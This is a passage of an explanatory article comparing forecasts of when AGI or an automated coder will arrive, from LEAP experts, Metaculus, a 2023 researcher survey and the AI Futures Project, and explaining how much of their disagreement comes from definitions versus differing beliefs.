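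Only some of the figures in the last column come directly from the forecasters. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century. They put the chance of it arriving this century at 80%, which makes the overall chance about 20% by 2039 and lower by 2029. The same adjustment moves their median from 2050 to the late 2050s. The Metaculus figures are based on the assumptions that the dates printed beside each median are the forecast's 25th and 75th percentiles, and that the probability rises evenly between them. The researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

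The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, while the other groups had to allow for such a slowdown. The project's forecasts are also the newest. LEAP's experts answered before GPT-6 Astra came out and before AI solved hundreds of open problems, and the researchers answered in the year GPT-4 was released.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

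The 2023 survey isolated the effect of the definition by dividing respondents at random and asking each group about a different one. The two medians were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. According to Sarma and colleagues, the date for full automation is later because someone must invent the technology and companies must then adopt it. Even with a single definition, changing how the question was asked moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

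On Metaculus, the forecast dates for the two definitions are 38 months apart. The weaker definition requires roughly the skills of a typical college graduate. For example, a single system has to solve SAT mathematics problems from a picture, explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explain what it did. For the stronger definition, the Longterm Wiki lists a Turing test (passing for a person in conversation), robotic skills, and high scores on MMLU and a programming benchmark. Language models met the MMLU requirement some time ago, so the robotics requirement probably explains much of the later date.

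But definitions can't explain the largest disagreement in the table, between the AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts. The AI Futures Project's milestone, TED-AI, requires more ability, since it has to beat top experts and not just nine professionals in ten. That should make the project's dates later than those of LEAP's experts, but they are decades earlier.

LEAP's conditions on price, availability and the panel's agreement might delay the date by a few years. But long before the 2050s, a system better than top experts at nearly everything would surely become cheap enough to sell, and its existence would be hard to dispute. The rest of the gap must come from different beliefs about AI and from how recently each group answered.

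Murphy and colleagues found that experts disagree widely even when they answer identical questions. Across all questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts for an AC are an even clearer case, because the three forecasters used the same definition, the same model and the same data:

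| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland nearly agree on how soon an AC could arrive, and their medians are only 26 months apart. But their 90% dates are 40 years apart, because Kokotajlo is almost sure that current methods will produce one, while Lifland sees a substantial chance that they won't. The ten-year mark falls between Halstead's median and Lifland's.
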